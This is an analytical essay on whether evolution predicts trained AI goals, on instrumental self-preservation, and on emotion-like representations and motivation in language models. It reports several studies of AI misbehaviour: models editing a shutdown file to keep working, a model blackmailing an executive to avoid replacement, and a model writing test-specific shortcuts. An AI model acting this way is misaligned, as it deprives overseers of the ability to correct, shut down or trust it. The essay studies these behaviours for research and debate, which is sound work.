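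The mechanism behind learned food aversions is also fairly well understood, thanks to experiments such as Dickinson and Balleine's on food that has made rats ill. Culture can't explain the results in laboratory rats. It would still be useful to know whether people in societies with very different diets learn these aversions in the same way.

A much weaker example is Geoffrey Miller's idea that people evolved to make art partly to attract mates, as peacocks grow tails. Kenrick and colleagues mention Picasso and John Lennon, whose talent brought them fame and lovers. They add that men draw more attention to their creativity than women do, especially when thinking about mating, and that women are likely to choose creative men.

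A sample of famous artists is a poor one because it leaves out everyone who painted for years and attracted nobody. Men might show off more because their societies reward them for it, and women might like creative men because they like successful ones. In a study that Ko and colleagues describe, people said they would be concerned mostly with status and hardly at all with finding a mate if they were trying to fulfil their potential. That doesn't refute Miller, because people needn't know what a motive evolved for, but it doesn't support him either. To make a better case for Miller's view, researchers would need a prediction that doesn't also follow from status-seeking. For instance, people might make less art once they have settled down with a partner, even if they still want status just as much, and this should happen in small foraging societies as well as in cities.

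## Does human evolution show what trained AI systems will want?

A liking for sweet food led people's ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads people to ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think this should worry anyone who trains an AI system. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a company could train a system to be helpful and end up with one that wants something else.

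Companies train these systems mainly by gradient descent. A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. A program measures how far the network's output is from what the company wants, then changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough changes, the network does well on the training examples. Nobody writes an aim into it, so its developers have to infer from its behaviour what, if anything, it is trying to do.

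### The argument from evolution

1. Selection favoured genes only for their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced don't aim at inclusive fitness. They want food, sex, company and other things that used to lead to it.
3. When people invented options their ancestors never had, they kept pursuing what they wanted, even where this no longer increased their fitness.
4. Gradient descent resembles selection in the way that matters here. It keeps whatever produces good behaviour during training, whether or not the system has the intended aim.
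5. So a system trained towards one aim may come to want something else that went with that aim during training, and may pursue it once it has new options.

The book makes this argument in a chapter that the online *Resources for Chapter 4* calls "You Don't Get What You Train For". It goes on to argue, as its authors summarize in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, that AIs will have preferences at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and that small differences will be enough for them to prefer a world without us. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says AIs needn't be hostile, because people tend to die as a side effect if AIs don't care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends.

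That conclusion doesn't follow from the five steps. My neighbour and I want slightly different things without endangering each other. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a small difference becomes a large one when one side is far more powerful, and human evolution is poor evidence for that.

The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument differently in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his critical review of the book. In his version, you can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from how selection or training produced it. Nobody could easily have predicted that people would like sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like enormous tails. But if we can't predict what a system will want, we can't predict that it will want something harmful, unless most of the things it might want are harmful. An argument this general would also apply to our great-grandchildren,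 who will grow up in conditions that selection never prepared them for.

Steps 2 and 3 have the best evidence, since people mostly act on adaptations to past conditions rather than on a desire for descendants. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the argument, adds that parental love has become less closely tied to inclusive fitness as people have found more ways to put their loved ones' welfare first. Critics have mostly attacked step 4 and step 1, which they say treats fitness as something selection was aiming at.

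### Was fitness ever the aim?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, thinks that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't a target. Some bacteria make a poison and an antidote that protects them from it. Making both uses energy, so selection sometimes favours bacteria that make them and sometimes those that don't. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that was rewarded for winning at the board game Go. For its training to resemble the bacteria's evolution, AlphaGo would have had to be rewarded for winning until it won regularly, and then for losing.

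Selection never consistently trained people to want one thing, but a developer can reward an AI system for a single aim from the start. If that is right, the human case can't show that training for a single aim fails, because human evolution didn't involve such training.

Sotala accepts the modest claim that a system may behave differently in new conditions and that we don't know by how much. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will go catastrophically wrong by default. People still want much of what their ancestors wanted. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office workers, but he would understand wanting respect, and might learn to get it in an office. He would probably cheer if he heard that healers had eradicated a disease.

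One reply to Sotala concedes that calling fitness the objective is sloppy, but holds that the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Some human drives, such as blinking, come with a fixed behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For nearly all of human history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned how diseases spread and eradicated smallpox, without acquiring any new drive. An AI system with similarly abstract aims could start doing things that nobody saw during its training.

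This reply seems right, so the argument can survive without step 1. But the warrior would have applauded the eradication of smallpox. The example shows that old motives can lead to very new behaviour, which the people who trained a system may or may not dislike.

### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell thinks human evolution is good news for AI alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he proposes judging evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist. On that measure, he says, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He doesn't think it matters that many individuals have no children or that few people think about fitness. In his view, Soares is like an engineer who criticises one part of a machine and ignores how well the machine works.

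Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants. Some people also consciously want descendants, and he suggests this is what the old nobility cared about when they talked of bloodlines. If other motives for having children failed, genes that inclined people to want descendants would become more common.

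His critics reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not its size. Suppose that carriers of gene A always have slightly more offspring than other animals, but each copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. If the environment can support only a fixed number of animals, A will spread until every animal carries it, even if the species then dies out. Gene B has the opposite effects and disappears, though a process that favoured larger populations would have kept it.

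Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that does too much damage can eventually die out. His critics accept that such selection happens but think it is much weaker than selection among genes within a population. They also accuse him of seeing an extreme result and then deciding that it had been the target.

The critics have the better account of selection. Cannell can still fairly point out that humans haven't gone extinct, which is the failure his opponents fear, so human evolution hasn't been a complete disaster. But this is only one case, and he admits that we wouldn't be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out. Survival is also a low standard for a developer. If a company tried to train an honest assistant and got a persuasive liar that spread to every computer in the world, the number of copies would hardly make the training a success.

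### Pope on what training shapes

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects to step 4. He also answers Soares's related claim that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", and his main comparison is human history.

Pope starts with how animals learn. An animal learns throughout its life, then dies, and nearly everything it learned is lost. Selection slightly changes which genes are common, and the next generation starts again. If a brain updates itself twice a second, in 20 years it makes

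2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for each step that selection takes. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. People became so much more capable in so short a time because they had found a way to stop throwing away what they learned.

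AI companies already use this kind of resource. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they delete after each slight change to the design. Pope therefore thinks evolution gives us no reason to expect the same sudden jump. He allows that progress could become very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems did research on AI.

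He makes a similar point about what people want. People who eat ice cream grew up in the modern world, tasted it, found it rewarding and learned to seek it out. They didn't train on the African savannah and then move to a city. In his terms, ancient and modern people are different training runs. Comparing them shows what happens when the same kind of learner has a different upbringing, not how a trained system's behaviour changes when its surroundings change.

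Elsewhere, Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward an AI system for doing bad things. One critic replied that this amounts to telling developers to use the right reward. Pope accepts that doing so isn't easy, especially since developers often use a reward function that was itself learned from examples, and don't know exactly what it rewards.

He is right about how selection differs from training, and the difference matters. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets a correction for each piece of text it predicts in training. People have so many proxies partly because feedback about fitness was slow and rare, but this reason doesn't apply to a system whose trainers can correct it constantly.

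But frequent correction helps only if it distinguishes the intended aim from others that produce the same behaviour. If users reward an assistant for answers they like, honest and flattering answers may both get high ratings, and more ratings from the same users wouldn't separate the two.

### Is training more like breeding dogs?

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* answers the book's fourth chapter by comparing training to dog breeding, in which the breeder knows what she wants and chooses which animals reproduce. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has drawn the same comparison. He thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the humans they bred would quite likely be friendly in any situation that humans now face. If the friendliest and cleverest of them ran the programme, it might keep working until their descendants were far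 more capable than anyone alive today.

Defenders of the original analogy point out that breeding also has unintended results. Breeding bulldogs and pugs for their faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them bright orange to us, because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Similarly, developers can shape only the traits they check, and an AI system can vary in more ways than a dog can.

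Zack Davis shares the worry about AI but disagrees with this argument for it. He replies that developers have far more control than breeders. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but developers can specify billions of examples of what a network should produce. Countless strange systems would fit all those examples, but neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so most of the strange ones are unlikely to appear. He thinks the difficulty is knowing which examples would teach the aim we want.

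This is a better question than whether training is more like selection or breeding, because researchers can study it. They can train a system in which two aims always go together, then separate the aims and see which one it pursues. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize in November 2025, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not offering a theory that data could refute. That is a reasonable criticism of the claim that AIs will end up with alien preferences. It is less fair to step 5, since trained systems have sometimes pursued a proxy instead of the intended aim, and researchers can measure how often this happens.

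### Byrnes's imaginary designer

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems might come to work like brains, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training. In a January 2025 review of the debate, he compares the human genome to the code a programmer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to training. But he thinks the human example is still a warning when compared this way.

He imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, then adds innate drives. She makes injuries painful and sweet food pleasant, and she makes people enjoy looking out from high places, where they can spot food and danger. She tests the design in Africa and adjusts it until people behave well by her standards, then leaves them alone until 2025.

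When Ev comes back, she finds people enjoying the view from mountains in video games and taking pills to suppress the appetite she gave them. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Few want fitness for its own sake. They still like sweet food and sex, as Sotala would point out, but Ev could hardly have foreseen what they would do about those desires.

Byrnes doesn't think it makes sense to ask whether Ev would be pleased that there are now so many people, because she is fictional and we can give her any ultimate goal we like. If people replaced their DNA with some other molecule that never caused cancer, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on that goal. Byrnes argues that she would be surprised either way, even though she had chosen and tested every drive.

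He also explains why abilities might carry over to new conditions better than values do. Experience keeps correcting people's beliefs and plans, but not what they care about. If an engineer has a false theory about bridges, she may find out when one falls down. Nothing comparable happens if she comes to prefer video games to exploring.

One obvious objection is that many of Ev's surprises were predictable, so a more careful designer might have avoided them. Another is that developers, unlike Ev, can test a system in a closed environment, look inside it and keep correcting it after release. Byrnes supports such tests but doubts that they could make anyone confident. He has watched people all his life and knows his own mind from the inside, yet he still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

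Byrnes's version of the argument is more convincing than the original because it assumes only a learner that has built-in drives and can keep inventing new options. Human history is decent evidence that such a learner will surprise its designer. It is weaker evidence about a system that learns mostly by imitating text, and Byrnes said in early 2025 that the AI systems of the time had hardly any of the open-ended inventiveness that worried him. Human history also isn't evidence that the surprises would be fatal, since Ev's humans don't know about her and have no power over her. Byrnes has other reasons for concern. *More reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies* reports that he agrees with about 90 per cent of the book and disputes some of the reasoning, but thinks its conclusions have more than enough support.

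### Would an AI system want to survive?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun used evolution to argue that we have less to fear from AI. They said that intelligence doesn't come with a drive to survive or dominate. Animals have these drives because selection favoured ancestors that stayed alive and competed successfully. AI systems haven't gone through that process, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect them to care whether they go on existing.

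Dan Hendrycks, who also works on AI safety, thinks AI systems do undergo selection. According to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, he expects this selection to give them the drives typical of evolved creatures, for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The selfish machine*, an online essay with nearly the same title, explains why AI systems might meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, each version of GPT builds on the last, and systems that sell badly disappear from the market.

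Even if AI systems meet all three conditions, the outcome depends on what the market selects for. Wolves that avoided people often survived, but people kept and bred the dogs that were easy to live with. A system that refused to let its owner turn it off would presumably lose customers. Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger for systems that copied themselves from computer to computer without anyone's permission, because the ones hardest to remove would spread.

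Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have a reply to Zador and LeCun that doesn't depend on selection. They argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running, because it can't achieve much once someone has turned it off. Suppose a system values finishing a task at 10 and has a 0.9 chance of finishing if it keeps running. If preventing a shutdown carries a penalty of 1, doing so has a net value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, while allowing the shutdown has a value of 0. The system should therefore prevent the shutdown, even though it places no value on its own survival.

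Both sides could be right, since Zador and LeCun are talking about a drive to survive for its own sake, and Omohundro and Bostrom about survival as a means. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to every system. If the system valued doing what its operators asked at more than 8, it should let them turn it off. The argument also assumes that the system chooses actions for their expected outcomes. A system that just carried out habits from its training might have no reason to stay running, or might resist being turned off without having a reason.

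### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave several language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the file that controlled the shutdown, and some, including OpenAI's o3, did so and carried on with the problems. o3 sometimes did this even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

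The models had also been told to solve the problems, so their interference with the shutdown may not have reflected a wish to live. When researchers at Google DeepMind made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering, which suggests those models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. In Palisade's later tests, however, some models interfered even when the instructions clearly told them not to.

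Language models could also imitate the human fear of death. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about machines that fight for their lives, and the people who wrote it got that fear from selection. This is a difficulty for Zador and LeCun, because a model could learn to act as if it had the fear without undergoing selection itself.

Changing the test could help distinguish between these explanations, much as changing the value of food helps show whether a rat is pressing a lever out of habit.

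| Why the model interferes | What we should find |
|---|---|
| It is following the instruction to finish | It stops when told clearly that the shutdown takes priority |
| It needs to keep running to finish the problems | It stops if another system will finish them just as well |
| Training has made it get round obstacles | It also gets round obstacles that have nothing to do with shutdown |
| It is imitating human writing | It interferes more when the situation resembles a story about a machine in danger |
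| It values its own survival | It interferes even when it has no task and the instructions are clear |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model. A model might also allow the shutdown because it recognised that it was in a test, and then we could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do elsewhere.

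## Does an artificial agent need emotions or drives to have goals?

The language models that interfered with their own shutdown had been told to finish some maths problems, but nobody had built hunger, fear or any other drive into them. Some designers of artificial agents think an objective like that is enough to give a system a goal. Others think an agent with several needs must have something like emotion to interrupt it and rank those needs. Antonio Damasio and his followers think real goals require a body, or at least some state that the agent has to maintain.

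### A stated objective

A chess program looks several moves ahead, gives each position a score and picks the move that leads to the best one. Its play is therefore goal-directed, though nothing in the program resembles a fear of losing.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that motivation needs only a ranking of situations as better or worse and a directive to move towards the better ones. On their view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. A program that merely predicts symbols has no ranking of this kind, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols, which they call grounding. They imagine an agent with no body that works entirely on the internet and tries to make a set amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares how much each method earns and does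 more of what pays. A person sets its goal and gets it past websites that block bots.

Anyone who thinks a desire is only a disposition to bring something about could say this agent wants the money. Sinhababu would probably disagree, because the agent takes no pleasure in a sale.

Chess is an easy case because the program has one objective, and the board doesn't change while it works out its move. Most agents outside games have several things to do and may have to drop one suddenly.

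### Simon on interruption

Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. His 1967 paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, starts from a nervous system that does one thing at a time but serves an organism with many needs, in a world full of unpredictable threats and opportunities. He thought such a system needs two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal, so that no single goal takes up all the organism's time. The other interrupts whatever the organism is doing when a need becomes urgent.

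Suppose a delivery robot has to drop off parcels, recharge its battery and keep out of the way of traffic. If it never stopped looking for a better route, it would never recharge, so it needs a rule for when a route is good enough. That rule won't protect it from traffic, though. If unloading a parcel takes 30 seconds, a van is 3 seconds away, and the robot checks the road only between jobs, the van will hit it. The robot also needs a process that watches the road all the time and can stop the unloading.

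Simon thought that this interruption mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place him in a tradition that goes back to Dewey, in which emotions arise when something interrupts a person who has several goals. Simon's mechanism is also close to Frijda's idea of control precedence.

Simon is right that an artificial agent with goals needs interruptions, but an interruption needn't be an emotion. Computers routinely interrupt one program to run another. Fear interrupts a person, but it also changes what she values and notices for some time afterwards.

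Some engineers have tried to build artificial emotions that change an agent's goals or the order in which it pursues them. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such work, describes a model that keeps re-evaluating its progress, threats and surprises, and uses the results to keep, adjust or abandon its goals. In another system, designed for robots that help in healthcare and education, an "emotion selector" changes the order of the robot's tasks. Li and colleagues use "artificial emotion" to mean internal states that affect decisions, without implying that the machine feels them as people do.

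Critics reply that emotional modules complicate a system and may not help it do its job. In one experiment in the survey, people found a robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but the robot took longer to finish an assembly task. This counts against displaying emotion to a user, but not against using an emotion-like state to decide what to do next. To test that use, engineers would have to compare the emotion-like state with a plain list of priorities that also allows interruptions.

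### Something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies that they would have to regulate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reports their argument that such a machine would have states that mattered to it, whereas an objective supplied from outside would not matter to it in the same way.

Zare contrasts a sentence about low power with low power itself. A language model can ignore the sentence or contradict it in the next line, but a robot with a flat battery stops. Zare doesn't think the machine has to be made of any particular material. A system that worked entirely through text could qualify if the quantity it monitored really limited what it could do next.

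Ma and Narayanan accept that every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism, but deny that this is necessary. They treat survival as a difficult, long-term goal in a changing world, and think another sufficiently difficult goal could take its place.

Vulnerability alone doesn't seem to be enough for a goal. A torch with a dying battery is vulnerable, but it isn't trying to do anything, because it has no process that measures the charge and acts to restore it. If an engineer adds one, she also decides what charge the torch should maintain, so this objective comes from outside too. Natural selection gave people their need for food in much the same way, and nobody concludes that their hunger isn't their own. Man and Damasio's claim may be easier to defend if it is about feeling, because a chess program is no evidence that a system with nothing to maintain could feel anything.

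Li and colleagues describe humanoid robots that moved less, and more cautiously, as their batteries ran down. Nobody had programmed the robots to act anxiously. They saved power because running out would have stopped them from finishing their tasks, so this behaviour doesn't show that they valued survival for its own sake.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin based an agent's reward on set points, like the body's normal temperature. In their homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for an action is how much closer it brings the agent to the set point:

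reward = distance from the set point before − distance after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

A meal is worth 3 to an agent when it is hungry and −3 when it has had enough, so the agent has a reason to stop eating. If every meal were worth 3, it would have a reason to keep eating forever.

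The agent also can't gain by letting its energy run down before a meal. It loses 3 points when its energy falls from 9 to 6, which cancels the 3 it gets from eating. This holds only if the designer also counts changes in energy between meals. If she counted only the gains from meals, the agent would do better to wait until its energy was very low before eating.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that talk to people. The agent's needs include being competent, reducing uncertainty, staying within legitimate bounds and caring for the user. The agent tries to keep each need within a target band instead of maximising it, so that it doesn't keep nurturing someone indefinitely. The urge to act on a need depends on the need's importance and how far it is from its target, and can rise steeply as the gap grows.

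How steeply an urge rises with its gap can change what the agent does first. Suppose reducing uncertainty has an importance of 1 and a gap of 6, and caring for the user has an importance of 3 and a gap of 3. If an urge equals importance times gap, the two urges are 1 × 6 = 6 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent comforts the user first. If an urge equals importance times the square of the gap, they are 1 × 36 = 36 and 3 × 9 = 27, so the agent first asks a question to clear up its uncertainty.

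An agent with set points can stop when its needs are met, rank those needs and keep a record of them that its designer can inspect. But the designer has to choose the set points, which is a version of the optimal reward problem that Singh and colleagues studied. A poor choice can have odd results. If a hospital robot has a set point of 10 for a patient's comfort, and the patient is at 12, the robot gets a reward of 2 for reducing her comfort to 10. Penalising only shortfalls would solve this, but it wouldn't stop a robot from learning to tamper with the gauge that measures comfort.

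The biggest risk comes from giving the agent a set point for its own survival. Almost any goal already gives an agent some reason to prevent its shutdown, and this set point would add another. Zare warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous, and that having something to lose wouldn't give it humane values. A designer could leave survival out, but Mikeda and Goertzel give their agent a general pull towards preserving itself, in addition to its conversational needs. They balance this against a pull towards exploration and change.

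### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Engineers chose the needs in these designs, but a language model might pick up something like emotions from its training, because people wrote most of the text it learns to predict. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's anger will make better predictions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

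As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate":

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They recorded the model's activations on each story, starting far enough in for the emotion to be apparent, and averaged them for each emotion.
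3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions. If the average for "afraid" were (5, 2) and the overall average were (4, 4), the result would be (1, −2).
4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The result is an emotion vector. These vectors respond to more than emotional words. When researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose became dangerous.

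The researchers tested whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs and seeing what changes. Like the electrical stimulation of Panksepp's rats, steering provides good evidence about causes.

Researchers wrote 64 activities and asked a model to choose between them two at a time, presenting each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model tended to choose activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

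The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15 per cent after a loss of 303. Of the 35 vectors they tried, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most.

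This is good evidence that the vectors play a part in how the model ranks options, but it is less clear that they work as a motive. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model reads about formatting tables might make it treat the task as hostile and avoid it for that reason. The experiment also measured only stated preferences, since the model didn't have to do any of the activities.

### Blackmail and cheating

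Other tests examined the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes one in which the model handles email for an imaginary company. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios, but the released version rarely does so.

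The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's anxious emails, and again when it reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Steering with "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Some other vectors had less obvious effects. For example, moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage.

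The figures for the steered model come from two later papers, both second-hand sources. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives a rate of 72 per cent when the researchers turned "desperate" up and "calm" down together, and 0 per cent when they did the reverse. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives the same figures for separate interventions, 72 per cent for turning "desperate" up and 0 per cent for turning "calm" up. Jeong's description fits Anthropic's account better, because Anthropic describes the effect of each vector separately.

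In the cheating test, the model had to write programs to requirements it could not meet without cheating. In one case, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method could. Its first attempts were correct but too slow. It then found that the test lists had something in common, and wrote a shortcut that worked on those lists but not on lists in general. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. On tasks of this kind, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

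When the researchers turned down the model's "calm" vector, it cheated more, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they turned up the "desperate" vector, cheating increased by just as much, but the model's tone was sometimes calm and methodical. So a developer can't rely on a model's tone to judge whether the "desperate" vector is affecting it.

It is unclear whether the "desperate" vector represents desperation itself. The vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it might partly represent the thought that time is short and no good options remain. In people, that thought is part of the appraisal that leads to desperation. To distinguish the thought from the emotion, researchers could steer the model with a vector for tight deadlines, taken from stories in which nobody is upset, and see whether cheating increases as much as it does with the "desperate"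 vector.

Steering affects other models too. Jeong tested nine much smaller models and found that the emotion in their text shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 scenarios, as measured by a separate emotion classifier. This shows that steering changes what the models write, but not that it changes what they pursue. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered the model Qwen3-8B and report effects on reasoning, safety and multi-step tasks. They found that, as with Claude's anger, a stronger emotion didn't always produce more of the same effect.

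### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave as a person with that emotion might. The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think this claims too much. In their view, emotions interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganise how she processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows her attention, speeds up her decisions and prepares her to act, and these changes last until the danger passes. Like Barrett, they stress that the same human emotion looks very different in the brain from one instance to the next, and they doubt that anything as consistent as a single vector could be an emotion. They conclude that the researchers found concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves.

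The argument from variety is weaker than it looks. Averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector even if the model represents fear differently in each one. The method therefore can't show whether Claude's fear is uniform or varies from story to story.

Goldenberg and Gross's argument about processing is better. Each time a language model produces a word, its computation has the same fixed structure, whether or not the text describes something frightening. The two argue that Claude's emotion representations affect its output just as any other feature of the text would, without narrowing its attention or speeding up its decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that the emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and they saw no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the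 "afraid" vector may be active for the sailor and then fade.

But a model with a fixed structure might still reorganise in some ways. How much a language model draws on each earlier part of a text depends on what the text says, and Sofroniew and colleagues think that a model could keep track of an emotion this way. Researchers could steer a model with the "afraid" vector and measure whether it draws more on the threatening parts of a text, and whether this continues after the steering stops. For Goldenberg and Gross, an emotion also includes a change in how likely someone is to act, and the "desperate" vector did make blackmail more likely.

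They don't require a body, or even conscious feeling, for emotion. They think a frightened crowd, which has no single body, can have a collective emotion in which its attention is fixed on the threat and it decides faster. They would accept that a language model had emotions if its representations produced lasting changes of this kind.

### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again. They rated explaining a piece of code high and counting to a billion low.

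In separate sessions, the models were told to choose one of two tasks and do it. The higher a model had rated a task, the more likely it was to choose it. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points above the other on average. The researchers stopped each session before the model began the task, so they measured its choice but not whether it would have persisted with the task.

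When the models did tasks one at a time, a language model acting as judge scored how much effort each answer showed. Motivation ratings made before the task had a correlation of 0.31 with effort, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and 0.18 with the length of the answer. Ratings made afterwards correlated more strongly, at 0.44 and 0.30, but by then the model's input included its own answer.

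The researchers also added a sentence or two to some of the tasks. Promising a $1,000 reward raised a model's rating and made it more likely to choose the task. Telling it that the task was too hard and that there was no point in trying lowered its rating, effort and performance. Encouraging sentences had mixed effects on effort and performance.

If a person's ratings, choices and effort were correlated like this, we would usually say that some tasks appealed to her more than others. Pigden's idea that a desire is the basis of many dispositions would support that. But the models' results have more ordinary explanations. A model can't count to a billion, so a low rating and a poor answer may both reflect the difficulty of the task. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to instructing it not to try, and these models learn to follow instructions.

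The ratings also followed human tastes. The researchers asked 162 people how motivated either a typical person or an AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with people's answers about a person and 0.39 with their answers about an AI system. People thought that volunteering at an animal shelter would appeal to a person but not to an AI system, and the models gave it a high rating. Language models have never done this work, so the rating probably comes from what people have written about animal shelters, but a rating can predict what a model will choose whatever its source.

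### Would a functional emotion feel like anything?

Anthropic says that none of its results show whether a language model feels anything, and Nahum and colleagues say the same about their ratings. People, too, can be motivated to do something without a matching feeling, as seemed to happen with the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless. If a state can direct a person's behaviour without her feeling it, finding a state that directs a model's behaviour isn't enough to show that the model feels it.

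A language model's report about its own feelings is much weaker evidence than a person's, because the model was trained on many descriptions of feelings and could produce a convincing answer whether or not it had any. A model's silence about feelings is also weak evidence that it has none, since a developer can train it not to talk about them. Anthropic warns that such training might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them.

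Zare suggests looking for emotional states that depend on what has happened to the system and that its training text can't fully explain. For example, a robot might become wary of a staircase after falling down it, and stay wary after an engineer deleted every written record of the fall. That would be better evidence that the wariness belonged to the robot and not to a character it was playing, but the robot might still feel nothing.
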